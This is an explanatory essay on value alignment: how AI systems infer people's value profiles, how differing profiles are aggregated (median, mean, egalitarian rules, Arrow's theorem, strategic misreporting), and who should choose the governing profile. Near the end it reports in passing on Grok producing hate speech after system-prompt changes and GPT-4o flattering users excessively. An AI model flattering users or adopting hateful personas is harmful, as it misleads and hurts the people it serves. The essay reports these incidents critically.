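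The form of the instruction also has a small effect. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit requests for advice into 15,000 questions with four possible actions each. When asked for the action that best fitted a named value, four models averaged 88.7 per cent accuracy. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who holds the value. Gemini's accuracy fell the most, by 3.9 per cent on average and 6.6 per cent for achievement. "Choose what best serves Ruth's comfort" may therefore be a safer instruction than "act as Ruth would".

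A profile may also have to guide decisions on subjects it never mentions. Sorensen and colleagues tested profiles on new items, but always from the same dataset. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) tested topics further from the original questions in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*. They created about 1,200 imaginary people from respondents to the World Values Survey and placed each on two scales, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. Three models played these people in about 4,000 conversations on 15 topics, including water limits for farmers and the retirement age. More than half of the imaginary people failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2 to 7 per cent drifted from them later.

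The topics may be part of the reason. The researchers derived the two scales from ten survey questions, and a farmer's position on those scales doesn't obviously imply a view on water limits. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) similarly finds that value priorities are most consistent across situations that share both a culture and a topic. An assistant applying a profile to a new subject therefore has good reason to ask first.

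### Preferences or values?

The most basic criticism is that a profile inferred from ratings may describe people's preferences rather than their values. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich (Li, 2026), summarises objections to treating the two as the same. People may prefer something because they are misinformed, have a passing wish, or have adapted to limited options. Li draws on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who call the approach *preferentist* and argue that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social role, worked out among the people concerned. For example, a profile based on one nurse's ratings cannot show what nursing ethics requires.

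A rater who says that an insulting joke about immigrants isn't toxic may value free speech, may have missed the insult, or may have heard so many such jokes that she no longer reacts. An encoder could write "tolerance for offensive language" in all three cases and predict her next rating correctly, so better predictions would not show which explanation is right. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values may fit the same ratings and that the encoder may choose among them arbitrarily.

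Sorensen and colleagues reply that people could edit the profile. They compare this to *reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher John Rawls's idea of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. The ratings supply the judgements, the encoder generates candidate principles, and the rater decides which principles she endorses. A rater who objects to "tolerance for offensive language" in her profile can replace it with her actual reason. This is a good answer in principle, but they did not try it with users and list human evaluation as future work.

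Some evidence suggests that users would find things to correct in the value profiles that models infer about them. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from a questionnaire and the other inferred by a language model from their conversations with it. Three-quarters thought the questionnaire chart represented them better. The model was at a disadvantage with values that had never come up in conversation.

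Questionnaires avoid inferring values from ratings, but the values people report only partly match the values behind their choices. When Huang and colleagues gave 47 Americans a values questionnaire and a set of dilemmas, the two correlated at only 0.41. A model that followed a questionnaire perfectly could still recommend things its user would not choose. Poole and Jahanbakhsh accept this because they want advice to reflect a person's priorities, not to predict their decisions. On that view, advice that differs from what the user would have done may be useful, provided the questionnaire describes the user accurately.

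Li's preferred remedy is to record more context. She draws on the distinction between *thin* concepts such as "good", which only evaluate, and *thick* ones such as "honest", which also describe. "Ines prefers no changes to her room" is thin, while "Ines objects when people decide things for her without asking" gives a reason that a model could apply to a new door lock as well as to the heating. A text can hold such reasons, unlike a set of weights, but an encoder given only ratings has to infer them.

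A more revealing profile also carries more risk. Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that advice matched to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, whether or not the adviser wants to help. An electricity company with Ines's profile could present a new tariff as a way to take control. The two researchers therefore want people's consent to be informed and revocable, and recommend telling users when a system has tailored an answer to their values.

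### Stereotypes and cultural fit

A model may also respond to a person's group instead of her profile. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, using 13 combinations of language and country. Naming a country often changed the models' answers substantially, but not always towards the answers people there had given in the survey. Atif and colleagues found that some models expressed their assigned values more faithfully after the researchers removed demographic details from the descriptions.

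One response is to leave such details out of the profile and describe only values. Sorensen and colleagues argue that this is also fairer, because people have some choice over their values but none over where they were born. They still recommend collecting demographic data separately, to check whether a system serves some groups worse. But leaving out the details may not remove every stereotype. On OpinionQA, almost everyone matched to one of the shared profiles was conservative, although the encoder was not given anyone's political affiliation. A model given the phrase "respects tradition" might similarly infer the rest of a conservative's opinions.

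Tests of cultural fit can hide these errors. A 2025 paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, cited by Li, challenges three assumptions behind such tests: that results stay the same when irrelevant details of the test change, that a good fit on a few topics predicts a good fit on others, and that instructions can reliably make a model represent a culture. In experiments by Wedgwood and colleagues, three of the four models came closest to the survey when asked to forecast how people in a country would answer, and did less well when told that the user came from there or when asked to play such a person. The improvements were mostly on subjects such as religion and gender roles, while trust in institutions remained difficult. A tester who asked only for forecasts about religion could easily overestimate how well a model would suit users from that country.

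When Huang and colleagues used five wordings of each prompt, the results varied by 9.3 per cent on the questionnaire but only 2.5 per cent on the dilemmas. Even consistent results can mislead. On the dilemmas, the ten models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the American participants' average, but the models were almost identical to one another, while correlations between individual participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

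## How differing profiles are combined

Ruth, Tom and Ines can each give the energy assistant a profile, in numbers or in words, but they share one boiler. When their profiles favour different actions, the assistant needs a rule for combining them. This step, called aggregation, is the last of the three steps of value inference.

### Dams and flows

VSD researchers often combine stakeholders' opinions of particular features instead of their profiles. Under the rule of *value dams and flows*, designers first drop every feature that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose (the dams). Among the remaining features, they favour those that many people welcome (the flows). The rule comes from *Value tensions in design* (2007), a study by Miller, Friedman, Jancke and Gill of the code-sharing system at a large software company. Researchers have typically treated a feature as a dam when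 about 7 to 10 per cent of stakeholders oppose it, but they have not agreed on a threshold.

Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, used the rule to compare the mock-ups of security systems for heart implants. Doctors can adjust these implants by radio, but an attacker with home-made equipment could change the settings of at least one model or make it deliver a large shock. The security can't be too strict either, because staff at an unfamiliar hospital may have to switch the implant off before an emergency operation. Eleven patients gave usable answers about which of eight systems they liked and disliked:

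| System | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband that also calls for help and warns of strong magnets | 5 | 3 |
| Device that medical staff hold against the patient's body | 3 | 0 |
| Implant that unlocks itself in an emergency | 3 | 2 |
| Password tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 |
| Ordinary password tattoo | 1 | 6 |
| Bracelet engraved with a password | 0 | 3 |
| Plain wristband | 0 | 4 |
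| Wristband with an extra function that the patient chooses | 0 | 4 |

With a threshold of 10 per cent, two objections are enough to rule out a system. This eliminates the most popular system and leaves only the device held by medical staff, which just three patients liked. For some objections, this seems right. One patient said that, because she was Jewish, a tattoo on the arm meant a concentration camp to her, and other patients' enthusiasm would not answer that objection. But other patients disliked the wristbands because they were ugly or inconvenient. The researchers counted dislikes of any strength, so a dam that required strong opposition might have kept the popular wristband.

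Denning and colleagues addressed this problem by choosing a set of systems. They started with the staff's device, which nobody disliked, and added the popular wristband. Seven of the 11 patients liked at least one of these. The ultraviolet tattoo was added for two patients who liked neither, and the remaining two liked none of the eight systems. The self-unlocking implant had better ratings than the tattoo, but it would have added little because patients tended to rate it and the staff's device similarly. Offering several systems also has a drawback, because anything that slows down medical staff in an emergency makes patients less safe.

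Patients can have different security systems, but the three residents have to share their heating. Each is a third of the household, so a threshold of around 10 per cent gives everyone a veto. If Ruth vetoes waiting, Tom vetoes heating now and either of them vetoes more messages from the assistant, no action is left. The residents would also have to judge every new option as it came up, whereas with a combined profile the assistant could evaluate options that nobody had rated.

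### The profile at the least distance

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the group profile that is closest to all the individual ones. They measure the overall distance as follows:

Uₚ = (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ |xᵢⱼ − xⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵢⱼ is the weight or rank that person i gives to value j, xⱼ is the group's weight or rank for that value, and wᵢ is the person's influence. A program finds the group profile that minimizes Uₚ.

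The number p, which is at least 1, sets how much large differences count compared with small ones. Doubling a difference multiplies its contribution to the sum by two when p = 1, by four when p = 2, and by eight when p = 3. In the limit as p grows, written p = ∞, only the largest difference matters.

Suppose Ines gives cost a weight of 0.1, Ruth gives it 0.2 and Tom, after an unexpectedly high bill, gives it 0.9. All three have equal influence. The table compares three possible weights for the household, with the best result in each column in bold.

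| Household's weight for cost | Sum of differences (p = 1) | Sum of squared differences (p = 2) | Largest difference (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.8** | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | **0.38** | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.41 | **0.4** |

With p = 1, the household's weight is the *median*, 0.2. If the weight rose slightly, it would move towards Tom but away from two other people, so the sum would increase. With p = 2, the weight is the *mean*, 0.4. With p = ∞, it is 0.5, the midpoint between the two extremes, and Ruth's weight has no effect. Values of p in between give intermediate results, such as about 0.46 for p = 3.

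Lera-Leri and colleagues follow earlier work on social choice, the theory of collective decisions, in calling p = 1 *utilitarian*, because it gives the best total result and usually stays close to the majority. They call p = ∞ *egalitarian*, because it does the most for the person furthest from the consensus, and link it to John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members. The mean is a compromise that gives some extra weight to people far from the consensus.

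These labels describe distances between profiles better than they describe how well off people are. Tom's profile may be the furthest from the household's, but he may still be the best off of the three, since he can afford the bill and doesn't feel the cold. The utilitarian label is also debatable. If the assistant chooses actions by a weighted sum, using the mean of everyone's weights gives the same choice as calculating each resident's total for every action and adding those totals together. A traditional utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of benefits, would therefore have reason to choose p = 2, provided that different residents' totals are comparable.

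Medians are also harder to use when a profile has several weights, because they may not add up to 1. Suppose that Ruth gives comfort, cost and self-determination weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Tom gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and Ines gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The medians are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7. The assistant would have to scale them up, and the result might no longer be at the least distance from the three profiles. Means always add up to 1 if each person's weights do.

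### Religion and permissiveness in 34 countries

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested their method on data from the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes. They treated each of 34 countries as one individual with two values, religiosity and permissiveness. If 40 per cent of a country's respondents said that religion was important in their lives, the country preferred religiosity to permissiveness to a degree of 0.4. They combined the countries' preferences twice, first weighting each country equally and then weighting by population. A combined figure above 0.5 means that the European consensus puts religiosity first.

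| p | Equal influence | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries are weighted by population, the consensus favours permissiveness at p = 1 and p = 2 and religiosity from p = 3 onwards. Large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain lean towards permissiveness, but as p rises, the result moves towards Georgia's value of 0.94. At p = ∞, population makes no difference. The result is then 0.580, the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and Czechia's 0.22, and the values of the other 32 countries could vary between those two without changing it.

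The researchers also combined judgements of particular actions on a scale from −1 to 1. When influence was weighted by population, the combined judgement of religious Europeans on parenthood by same-sex couples was 0.007 for p = 1 and −0.128 for p = 2. An official could therefore reverse the consensus on a contested question by changing p, even if everyone's answers stayed the same.

The figures are weak evidence of what Europeans value. Someone can be religious and permissive, but the test treats the two as opposites and infers both from one question about religion. Each country's figure is also a share of its population, so a country split evenly between devout and secular people gets the same figure as one where everybody is undecided. Lera-Leri and colleagues present the test as a simplified example, and it is enough to show how much can depend on p.

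### When majorities go round in a circle

A household that has only rankings might prefer to vote on the values two at a time. Suppose the residents rank them like this:

- Ruth: comfort ≻ cost ≻ self-determination
- Tom: cost ≻ self-determination ≻ comfort
- Ines: self-determination ≻ comfort ≻ cost

Ruth and Ines outvote Tom to put comfort above cost. Ruth and Tom outvote Ines to put cost above self-determination. Tom and Ines outvote Ruth to put self-determination above comfort. Each resident ranks the three values consistently, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so they don't give the household a ranking.

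Voting in rounds would hide the cycle. If the residents vote on comfort and cost first, comfort wins and then loses to self-determination. If they start with cost and self-determination, comfort wins the final vote. If they start with self-determination and comfort, cost wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem that rules out a perfect replacement for majority voting. In its usual modern form, it sets five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

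- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **An orderly result:** the group's ranking is always total and transitive, so it may contain ties but no cycles.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone strictly prefers one value to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of two values depends only on how each person orders those two.
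- **No dictator:** there is nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that when two or more people rank at least three values, no rule for combining their rankings can meet all five of these conditions: (1) it works for any set of individual rankings; (2) it always produces a consistent group ranking, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C; (3) it ranks one value above another whenever everyone does; (4) its ranking of any two values depends only on how people rank those two; and (5) no one person's preferences always decide the result. Majority voting on each pair of values fails only the second, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

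When the distance method uses positions in a ranking, it also has to give something up, in this case independence. For instance, if Ruth moves self-determination from last place to between comfort and cost, comfort's lead over cost in her list grows, which can change the household's order of the two. The method always produces a ranking, but the ranking can be uninformative. In the cycle above, each value is first, second and third once, so all three tie in second place for p = 1, 2 and ∞.

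Weights avoid the theorem's impossibility result because they contain more information than rankings. The mean of everyone's weights meets four of the conditions but not independence as Arrow defined it. If Tom's weight for cost falls from far above his weight for comfort to just above it, the household may start to rank comfort above cost, even though nobody's own ranking has changed. The mean does meet a weaker form of independence, in which the group's order of two values depends only on the weights people give to those two.

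This way around Arrow's theorem assumes that a weight of 0.6 means the same from Ruth as from Tom. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's problem returns if the numbers measure how strongly each person prefers something but can't be compared between people. Making each person's weights add up to 1 doesn't prove that they care equally about the heating.

It also causes trouble when the list of values changes. Suppose that Ruth and Tom are the only residents, and that comfort and cost are the only values. Ruth's weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and Tom's are 0.3 and 0.7, so cost leads on average by 0.55 to 0.45. Then someone adds quiet to the list. Ruth gives it no weight, but Tom gives it 0.6 and shrinks his other weights in proportion, to 0.12 for comfort and 0.28 for cost. Comfort now leads cost by 0.36 to 0.34. Neither of them has changed their mind about comfort and cost, but Tom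 now gives those two values less weight in total. Designers may therefore affect how the existing values rank when they add a new one.

### A consensus that represents nobody

Lera-Leri and colleagues also applied their method to 795 of the profiles estimated from the energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân. With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first place, and leadership, cooperation and self-determination tied behind them. With p from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness moved ahead of nature, and the other three remained tied. With p = ∞, all five values tied in third place.

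The five values tie because, among 795 people, any given value is likely to be ranked first by someone and last by someone else, and the midpoint between first and fifth place is third. The egalitarian result is fair to the people at the extremes, but it gives the municipality no guidance.

The utilitarian rule failed in a similar way. The researchers combined the residents' value-option matrices, which record the values each person considers relevant to each policy. Only 45 per cent of residents made the most common link, between leadership and the policy in which the municipality takes the lead. Because no link had a majority, the combined matrix contained only zeros with p = 1, which would mean that no value was relevant to any policy. With p = ∞, every cell contained 0.5. Only the mean was informative, because it preserved the share of residents who had made each link.

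A mean profile can also be far from every individual's profile. The three profiles whose medians added up to 0.7 have a mean that gives a third to each value, which none of the residents would recognise as their own view. However, with the earlier scores for the cold evening, the assistant would ask first under this mean profile, because asking scores 0.70 and each alternative scores 0.53. Asking is Ines's favourite and a close second for the others. So a mean that describes the residents poorly can still lead to a reasonable decision when a good compromise is available.

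The danger is greater when people fall into separate camps. Suppose that ten households share a heating network, and six of them give cost a weight of 0.1 while four give it 0.8. The mean is 0.38, and a system that followed it might annoy all ten. *Clustering* replaces the single consensus with several profiles. One common procedure works as follows:

1. Choose the number of groups, here two, and start with a provisional profile for each.
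2. Assign each household to the profile closest to its own.
3. Replace each profile with the mean of the households assigned to it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until no household changes group.

With sensible starting profiles, the procedure quickly finds the two groups at 0.1 and 0.8. Real profiles are rarely so clearly separated, and someone still has to choose the number of groups. With two groups, a household at 0.45 would have to join one whose profile is 0.35 away, while with ten, clustering would no longer combine anything. The right number also depends on the subject, since Sorensen and colleagues found that shared profiles worked better for toxicity ratings than for moral judgements.

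In future work, Lera-Leri and colleagues plan to use clustering to find communities with similar profiles, calculate a consensus for each, and combine the results into one profile. The last step could again produce a profile far from any community's own, just as averaging 0.1 and 0.8 gives 0.45. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* avoids this by keeping the groups' agreements separate.

Even a shared system can sometimes follow several profiles. The heating network could offer the households two tariffs, one for people who want heat at any price and one for people who will wait for cheap power. The energy assistant could follow Ines's profile in her bedroom and a combined profile in the kitchen.

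### One false report

Tom may have overstated his weight of 0.9 for cost. Suppose his true weight is 0.5. If he reports that, the egalitarian rule gives the household a weight of 0.3, halfway between his and Ines's. If he claims 0.9, it gives 0.5, which is exactly what he wants. The same lie raises the mean from about 0.27 to 0.4, which helps him less, and leaves the median at 0.2.

In a large group, the difference is much greater. If 794 residents of a municipality have weights spread between 0.1 and 0.2, and one more claims 0.9, the egalitarian result jumps from 0.15 to 0.5, while the mean moves by about 0.001. In the European data, if Czechia had reported 0 instead of 0.22, that one change would have lowered the egalitarian figure from 0.58 to 0.47 and made Europe put permissiveness first.

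A false report can be a mistake as well as a lie, since a program that estimates profiles can get someone's values wrong. With p = ∞, one resident whose profile is badly wrong can have more influence than hundreds whose profiles are accurate. This is a strong practical argument against the egalitarian rule when profiles are estimates, even for someone who accepts its ethics.

The median resists exaggeration. If Tom's true weight is above the median, he can't raise the median by claiming a higher weight, and claiming a lower one could only reduce it. But two residents who coordinate their answers can still move the median, and this protection covers only one value at a time. If the assistant rescales several medians so that they add up to 1, a false answer about quiet could affect the final weight for cost.

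Rankings can also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that when three or more options can win, any voting rule that doesn't let one voter always decide the outcome will sometimes let a voter get a better result by giving a false ranking. The median avoids this problem in a narrower case, where the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point.

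Exaggeration doesn't shift the median for the same reason that minorities' strong preferences don't. Whether Tom's true weight is 0.3 or 0.9, the household's weight is 0.2, even if the higher figure means he can't pay the bill. If a rule adjusted the result for his hardship, he could get the same adjustment by pretending, unless the other residents could check.

### Choosing p

Lera-Leri and colleagues recommend that decision-makers plot the effects of different choices of p before selecting one. In the Dutch rankings, moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduced the largest gap between where a resident and the group ranked a value from three places to two, but increased the average gap by 8 per cent. They also look for the p whose consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian results. This p was close to 3 for the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 for the European data. The same p can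 therefore favour the majority in one group and the minority in another, so a municipality can't simply reuse a p that worked elsewhere.

However, a plot can't show whether a one-place improvement for the people at the extremes justifies an 8 per cent loss for the average resident. Answering that question requires a value judgement of the kind the profiles were supposed to supply, and the formula doesn't specify who has the authority to make it. Deciding how much influence to give each person raises the same difficulty. Tom might argue that he should count double because he pays the bills, and Ruth that she should because she is at home all day.

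Lera-Leri and colleagues hope to let each individual choose an ethical principle before aggregation. In the household with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, Ines and Ruth would do best with p = 1, which gives a combined weight of 0.2, and Tom with p = ∞, which gives 0.5. If they voted, p = 1 would win two to one, but they would first have to agree to let the majority decide.

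## Who decides which profile governs

The *governing profile* is the one a system follows when the profiles of the people concerned disagree. It may be one person's profile, a combination of several, or a default that a company wrote before it had any customers. When three housemates vote on how to combine their profiles, they have already decided that each of them gets one vote and their neighbour gets none. Someone makes a similar decision about who has a say, and how much it counts, for every system that acts on people's values, often without noticing.

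Suppose Marta, who is 84 and has early-stage dementia, lives in a nursing home. She sometimes gets up at night to walk in the corridor, which she enjoys. A monitor in her room can do nothing, ask over a loudspeaker whether she needs help, or call the night nurse. Marta cares most about her freedom, while her son Pieter cares most about her safety because she fell last year. The nurse looks after 30 residents and wants to be called only when somebody needs her. The managers want to avoid falls and lawsuits.

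The home and the monitor's maker face four decisions:

| Decision | In the nursing home |
|---|---|
| Whose profiles count? | Marta's alone, or also those of Pieter, the nurse and the neighbour whom Marta wakes |
| Who picks the governing profile? | Marta, Pieter, the managers, the monitor's maker or a health authority |
| What may no profile override? | Perhaps that the monitor never locks Marta in, and always calls the nurse after a fall |
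| Who may change any of this later? | Perhaps Pieter, if Marta's memory gets worse, or the maker, through a software update |

Different people can make each decision. The managers could ask everyone for a profile and then choose Pieter's. Or they could let Marta choose, while the maker keeps the power to change her options overnight. The last decision is easy to overlook, but whoever can change the rules later can undo the other three.

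### Why designers cannot leave the choice to the system

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot avoid imposing their own ethics by having an AI system learn society's, as some researchers hope, because society has no single combined view. The result depends on *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to find out what those people think) and *aggregation* (how to combine their views). Measurement and aggregation produce the governing profile from the profiles of those with standing, so whoever controls these two steps has a large influence on what it contains.

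Baum's main example of standing is a self-driving car. Driving fast saves the occupants time, while driving slowly saves energy, which is better for almost everyone else. According to a study he cites, a car's energy efficiency per mile can vary by 13 per cent depending on its programming. If the car learns only from its occupants, the people who live with the pollution have no standing. The manufacturer also has to choose a default for occupants who never change the settings.

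How values are measured can matter just as much. Suppose a driver believes that people should drive slowly to protect the environment, but drives fast herself. A self-driving car would go fast if it inferred her values from her behaviour, but slowly if it used her stated beliefs. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The rates ranged from −6 per cent, which makes later gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes later gains worth nothing. Some of this variation arose because the studies covered different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to have come from their methods. A designer could therefore pick the method that gives the answer she wants.

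If designers sort people into groups before combining their views, the boundaries between the groups can change the result, just as the boundaries of electoral districts can change the result of an election. This difficulty with aggregation is separate from the choice between means and medians.

A system can help people reconsider these choices, but it cannot make the first ones. In the United States and other countries, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Similarly, the nursing home could let residents' relatives vote on whether the nurses should have a say, but someone would first have to choose the relatives as voters.

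Baum concludes that the case for following society's views is weaker than it looks, and that the case for building in a chosen ethical view is therefore stronger. He is right that asking people doesn't free designers from ethical decisions, but asking still helps. A manager who talks to Marta, Pieter and the nurse has to decide how much weight to give each of them, but she also learns that Marta enjoys her walks, which she might not have guessed from a report about falls.

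People may also try to influence the result. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a later paper by Baum, considers attempts to change society's combined values to steer an AI that follows them. The most extreme methods, such as genocide, change who is there to be counted. Any nursing home could use milder ones. For example, managers who sent relatives a questionnaire in the week after a bad fall would probably get a profile that ranks safety first.

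### Five candidates

*The user* usually knows more than anyone else about what she wants, and she lives with the consequences. If Marta would rather risk another fall than have a nurse follow her about, she is the one who may get hurt and the one who gains the freedom. She also notices immediately when the monitor's response isn't what she wanted. The argument is weaker when other people bear the consequences, as with the fast car. It can also be unclear who the user is. The monitor tracks Marta, but the nurse receives its alerts and the home pays for it.

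*The people affected* have a claim based on fairness, since people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The neighbour whom Marta wakes gets nothing from the monitor and cannot adjust it, so she may need protection more than Marta does. But it is not obvious where to stop adding people, and a large group with a small stake can outvote one person with a large stake. If ten residents each want slightly more quiet, Marta could lose her walks altogether. The home could give people influence in proportion to their stake, but then someone has to judge how much a walk matters to Marta and an hour's sleep to her neighbour.

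*The organisation that deploys the system* has duties to everyone in the building, and its managers know that there is one nurse at night and that the corridor floor is slippery. Neither Marta nor Pieter can decide how to divide the nurse's time between 30 residents. If something goes wrong, families and inspectors also know whom to hold responsible. But the managers have their own interests. An unnecessary call does them little harm, while a fall could lead to a lawsuit, so they may put safety above freedom for every resident. Marta can't easily move elsewhere if she disagrees.

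*The developer* can learn from failures in many homes at once. If its monitor mistakes a resident lying on the floor for one asleep in bed, the company can correct the error everywhere. It can also build in protections that customers cannot remove, which matters if some would like to. But a mistaken priority also reaches every home. The company's engineers have probably never met Marta, and they may care more about pleasing the managers who buy the monitor than the residents who live with it.

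*A public body* can protect people who are neither users nor customers, and courts and voters can hold it to account. It might work with a citizens' panel, a group of ordinary people, often chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. The panel's members have no product to sell, and they have time to consider arguments that a survey would leave out. But whoever chooses the panel's questions and experts can influence its recommendations, and a few dozen people cannot include every minority. Governments also have interests in the systems they run. And neither a ministry nor a panel can know each person's preferences, such as whether Marta minds a voice from the wall at three in the morning.

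None of the five has a good claim to all four decisions, so it makes sense to divide the decisions among them. The law could forbid locking residents in, and the developer could make the monitor unable to do it. The managers could decide how many calls one nurse can answer, and Marta could decide whether the monitor speaks to her. Disputes would remain where these powers overlap. Calling the nurse, for example, affects both Marta's freedom and the nurse's time, so the home would need to say in advance who settles such cases.

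### Do AI practitioners share the public's priorities?

Who chooses the profile would matter less if everyone had similar priorities. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups in the United States: 743 people selected to match the census; 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling data; and 175 AI practitioners. Removing participants who failed more than one attention check left 516, 607 and 140, respectively.

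Participants first chose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. They then rated seven values in particular settings: a clinic predicting disease, a bank predicting whether applicants would repay loans, a company matching advertisements to viewers, and a film recommendation service. Finally, they said which value developers should put first when two conflicted.

Among the public, 76 per cent put safety in their top five values, and more than 60 per cent chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. Yet in the particular settings, they rated most of the seven values, including fairness, as less important than the public did. These results are compatible because someone can rank fairness above most other values and still consider it less important than other people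 do.

The groups agreed about many conflicts. Majorities put safety above autonomy and transparency, and privacy above performance and fairness. The public was almost evenly split between performance and fairness. Practitioners leaned more towards fairness, but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for characteristics such as politics and gender. The paper is inconsistent about crowdworkers. Its text describes them as less likely than the public to put performance first, but its regression results suggest the opposite.

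Practitioners' ratings were modestly lower than the public's, by up to 0.10, where a typical rating in the bank scenario was about 0.8. Replacing the bank with the film service lowered the ratings for fairness and accountability by 0.18. For most values, the setting mattered more than whether the person worked in AI.

The make-up of the groups explains part of the gap. Women and black respondents rated most values as more important, but only 40 per cent of the practitioners were women and 2.2 per cent were black, compared with 52 and 15 per cent of the public. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that these demographic differences account for about 15 per cent of the practitioners' lower ratings. Practitioners were also twice as likely as the public to describe themselves as liberal (52 against 26 per cent), which accounts for about 27 per cent of the difference over fairness. A more representative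 workforce might therefore narrow the gap but not close it.

The practitioner sample is the weakest part of the study. The researchers recruited 156 of the 175 practitioners through Twitter and relied on practitioners' own accounts of their work. The survey also took place before chatbots became everyday products, so both groups may have changed their minds. Still, the results give developers good reason not to assume that their customers share their priorities.

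Survey results are a weaker reason to let the majority decide. A designer who applied the public's general preference for safety over autonomy would have Marta's monitor call the nurse every time she got up, although nobody in the survey was thinking about a nursing home. A widely held value can also be wrong. Jakesch and colleagues say that opinion research can inform ethical reasoning but not replace it. They suggest that guidelines could ask practitioners to justify any choice that goes against a common preference. Practitioners would still decide, but others could see and challenge their reasons.

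### Who has the final word over a chatbot

Chatbots already have a built-in order of authority. A *system prompt* is a company's written instructions to a language model, which take precedence over what the user types. If the system prompt forbids copyrighted content and a user asks for a picture of the video game characters Mario and Luigi, the model should refuse. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a "chain of command" with the model developer's basic rules at the top. The company that builds a product on the model can add instructions within those rules, and users can add their own within both, though they often can't read the instructions above theirs.

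If the nursing home's monitor ran on such a model, Marta's written profile would rank near the bottom in priority. She could write "don't call the nurse unless I ask", but the home's instructions could require a call whenever she left her bed. The model would follow the home's instructions, and Marta might think it had misunderstood her.

Some developers publish their system prompts, which lets outsiders see how quickly the rules can change. Anthropic's instructions for its Claude models at first allowed some creative writing with sexual or violent themes, but within a few months they ruled out graphic sexual or violent content. On 9 July 2025, xAI removed an instruction telling its chatbot Grok not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims, then added a similar one three days later. On 15 July, it told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs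 of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. Grok had adopted racist personas and produced hate speech that month, which xAI blamed on unauthorised changes to the prompt.

A quick change can also be an improvement. OpenAI edited a system prompt to reduce the harm when GPT-4o began flattering users too much. But in all these cases, the company made the final decision. Publication let users notice a change and complain about it, but not prevent it.

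Consultation doesn't necessarily give people more power. The 500 Americans in the moral graph study, which OpenAI supported, helped rank values but got no vote on whether any company would train a model to follow the result.

To find out how much control people want, Neumann and colleagues analysed 1,309 system prompts and sorted their contents into seven topics, including safety, communication style and the role the AI should play. They then showed examples to 109 people, about nine in ten of whom used AI at least weekly. Only 12 per cent had been completely unaware that such instructions existed.

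| What participants wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| Some transparency about system prompts, always or in some situations | 89% |
| Some influence over them | 79% |
| To set the prompt according to their preferences | 20% |
| To choose between ready-made options | 15% |
| To have the prompt adapt automatically | 14% |
| To edit the prompt without restrictions | 8% |
| No influence | 13% |

The participants wanted transparency even though most saw risks in it. Seventy-three per cent accepted that publishing system prompts could create security problems, and 57 per cent that it could lead to misuse. Many also had reasons for not wanting complete control. One did not want to "act as a developer for the AI" without knowing how changes would affect its answers. Another worried that people would use full control to get instructions for making weapons.

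Participants were most comfortable with instructions about safety and legal compliance, and least comfortable with those that gave the AI a role or identity. This fits an arrangement in which developers set some limits and users choose settings within them. But participants answered questions about their own use of chatbots, not about who should decide when one person's settings affect somebody else, as Marta's affect the nurse. The sample was also small, and people who say they want settings may never use them.

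The researchers also asked participants to rate the thirteen values that VSD researchers commonly use. Privacy came first, with an average of 4.72 out of 5, but even the lowest-rated value averaged 3.32. These figures would be little help to a developer choosing between two highly rated values. When participants could choose at most five values for each topic, freedom from bias came first on average and privacy fell to third, so the top value depended on the method of measurement even within this one survey.

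### People who cannot speak for themselves

Some people affected by a system cannot say what they want or object to the result. Baum points out that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Leaving children out could shift a system's values, for instance because young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Parents may represent their children's interests fairly well, but people not yet born have no such representatives, and there could be vastly more of them than people alive today.

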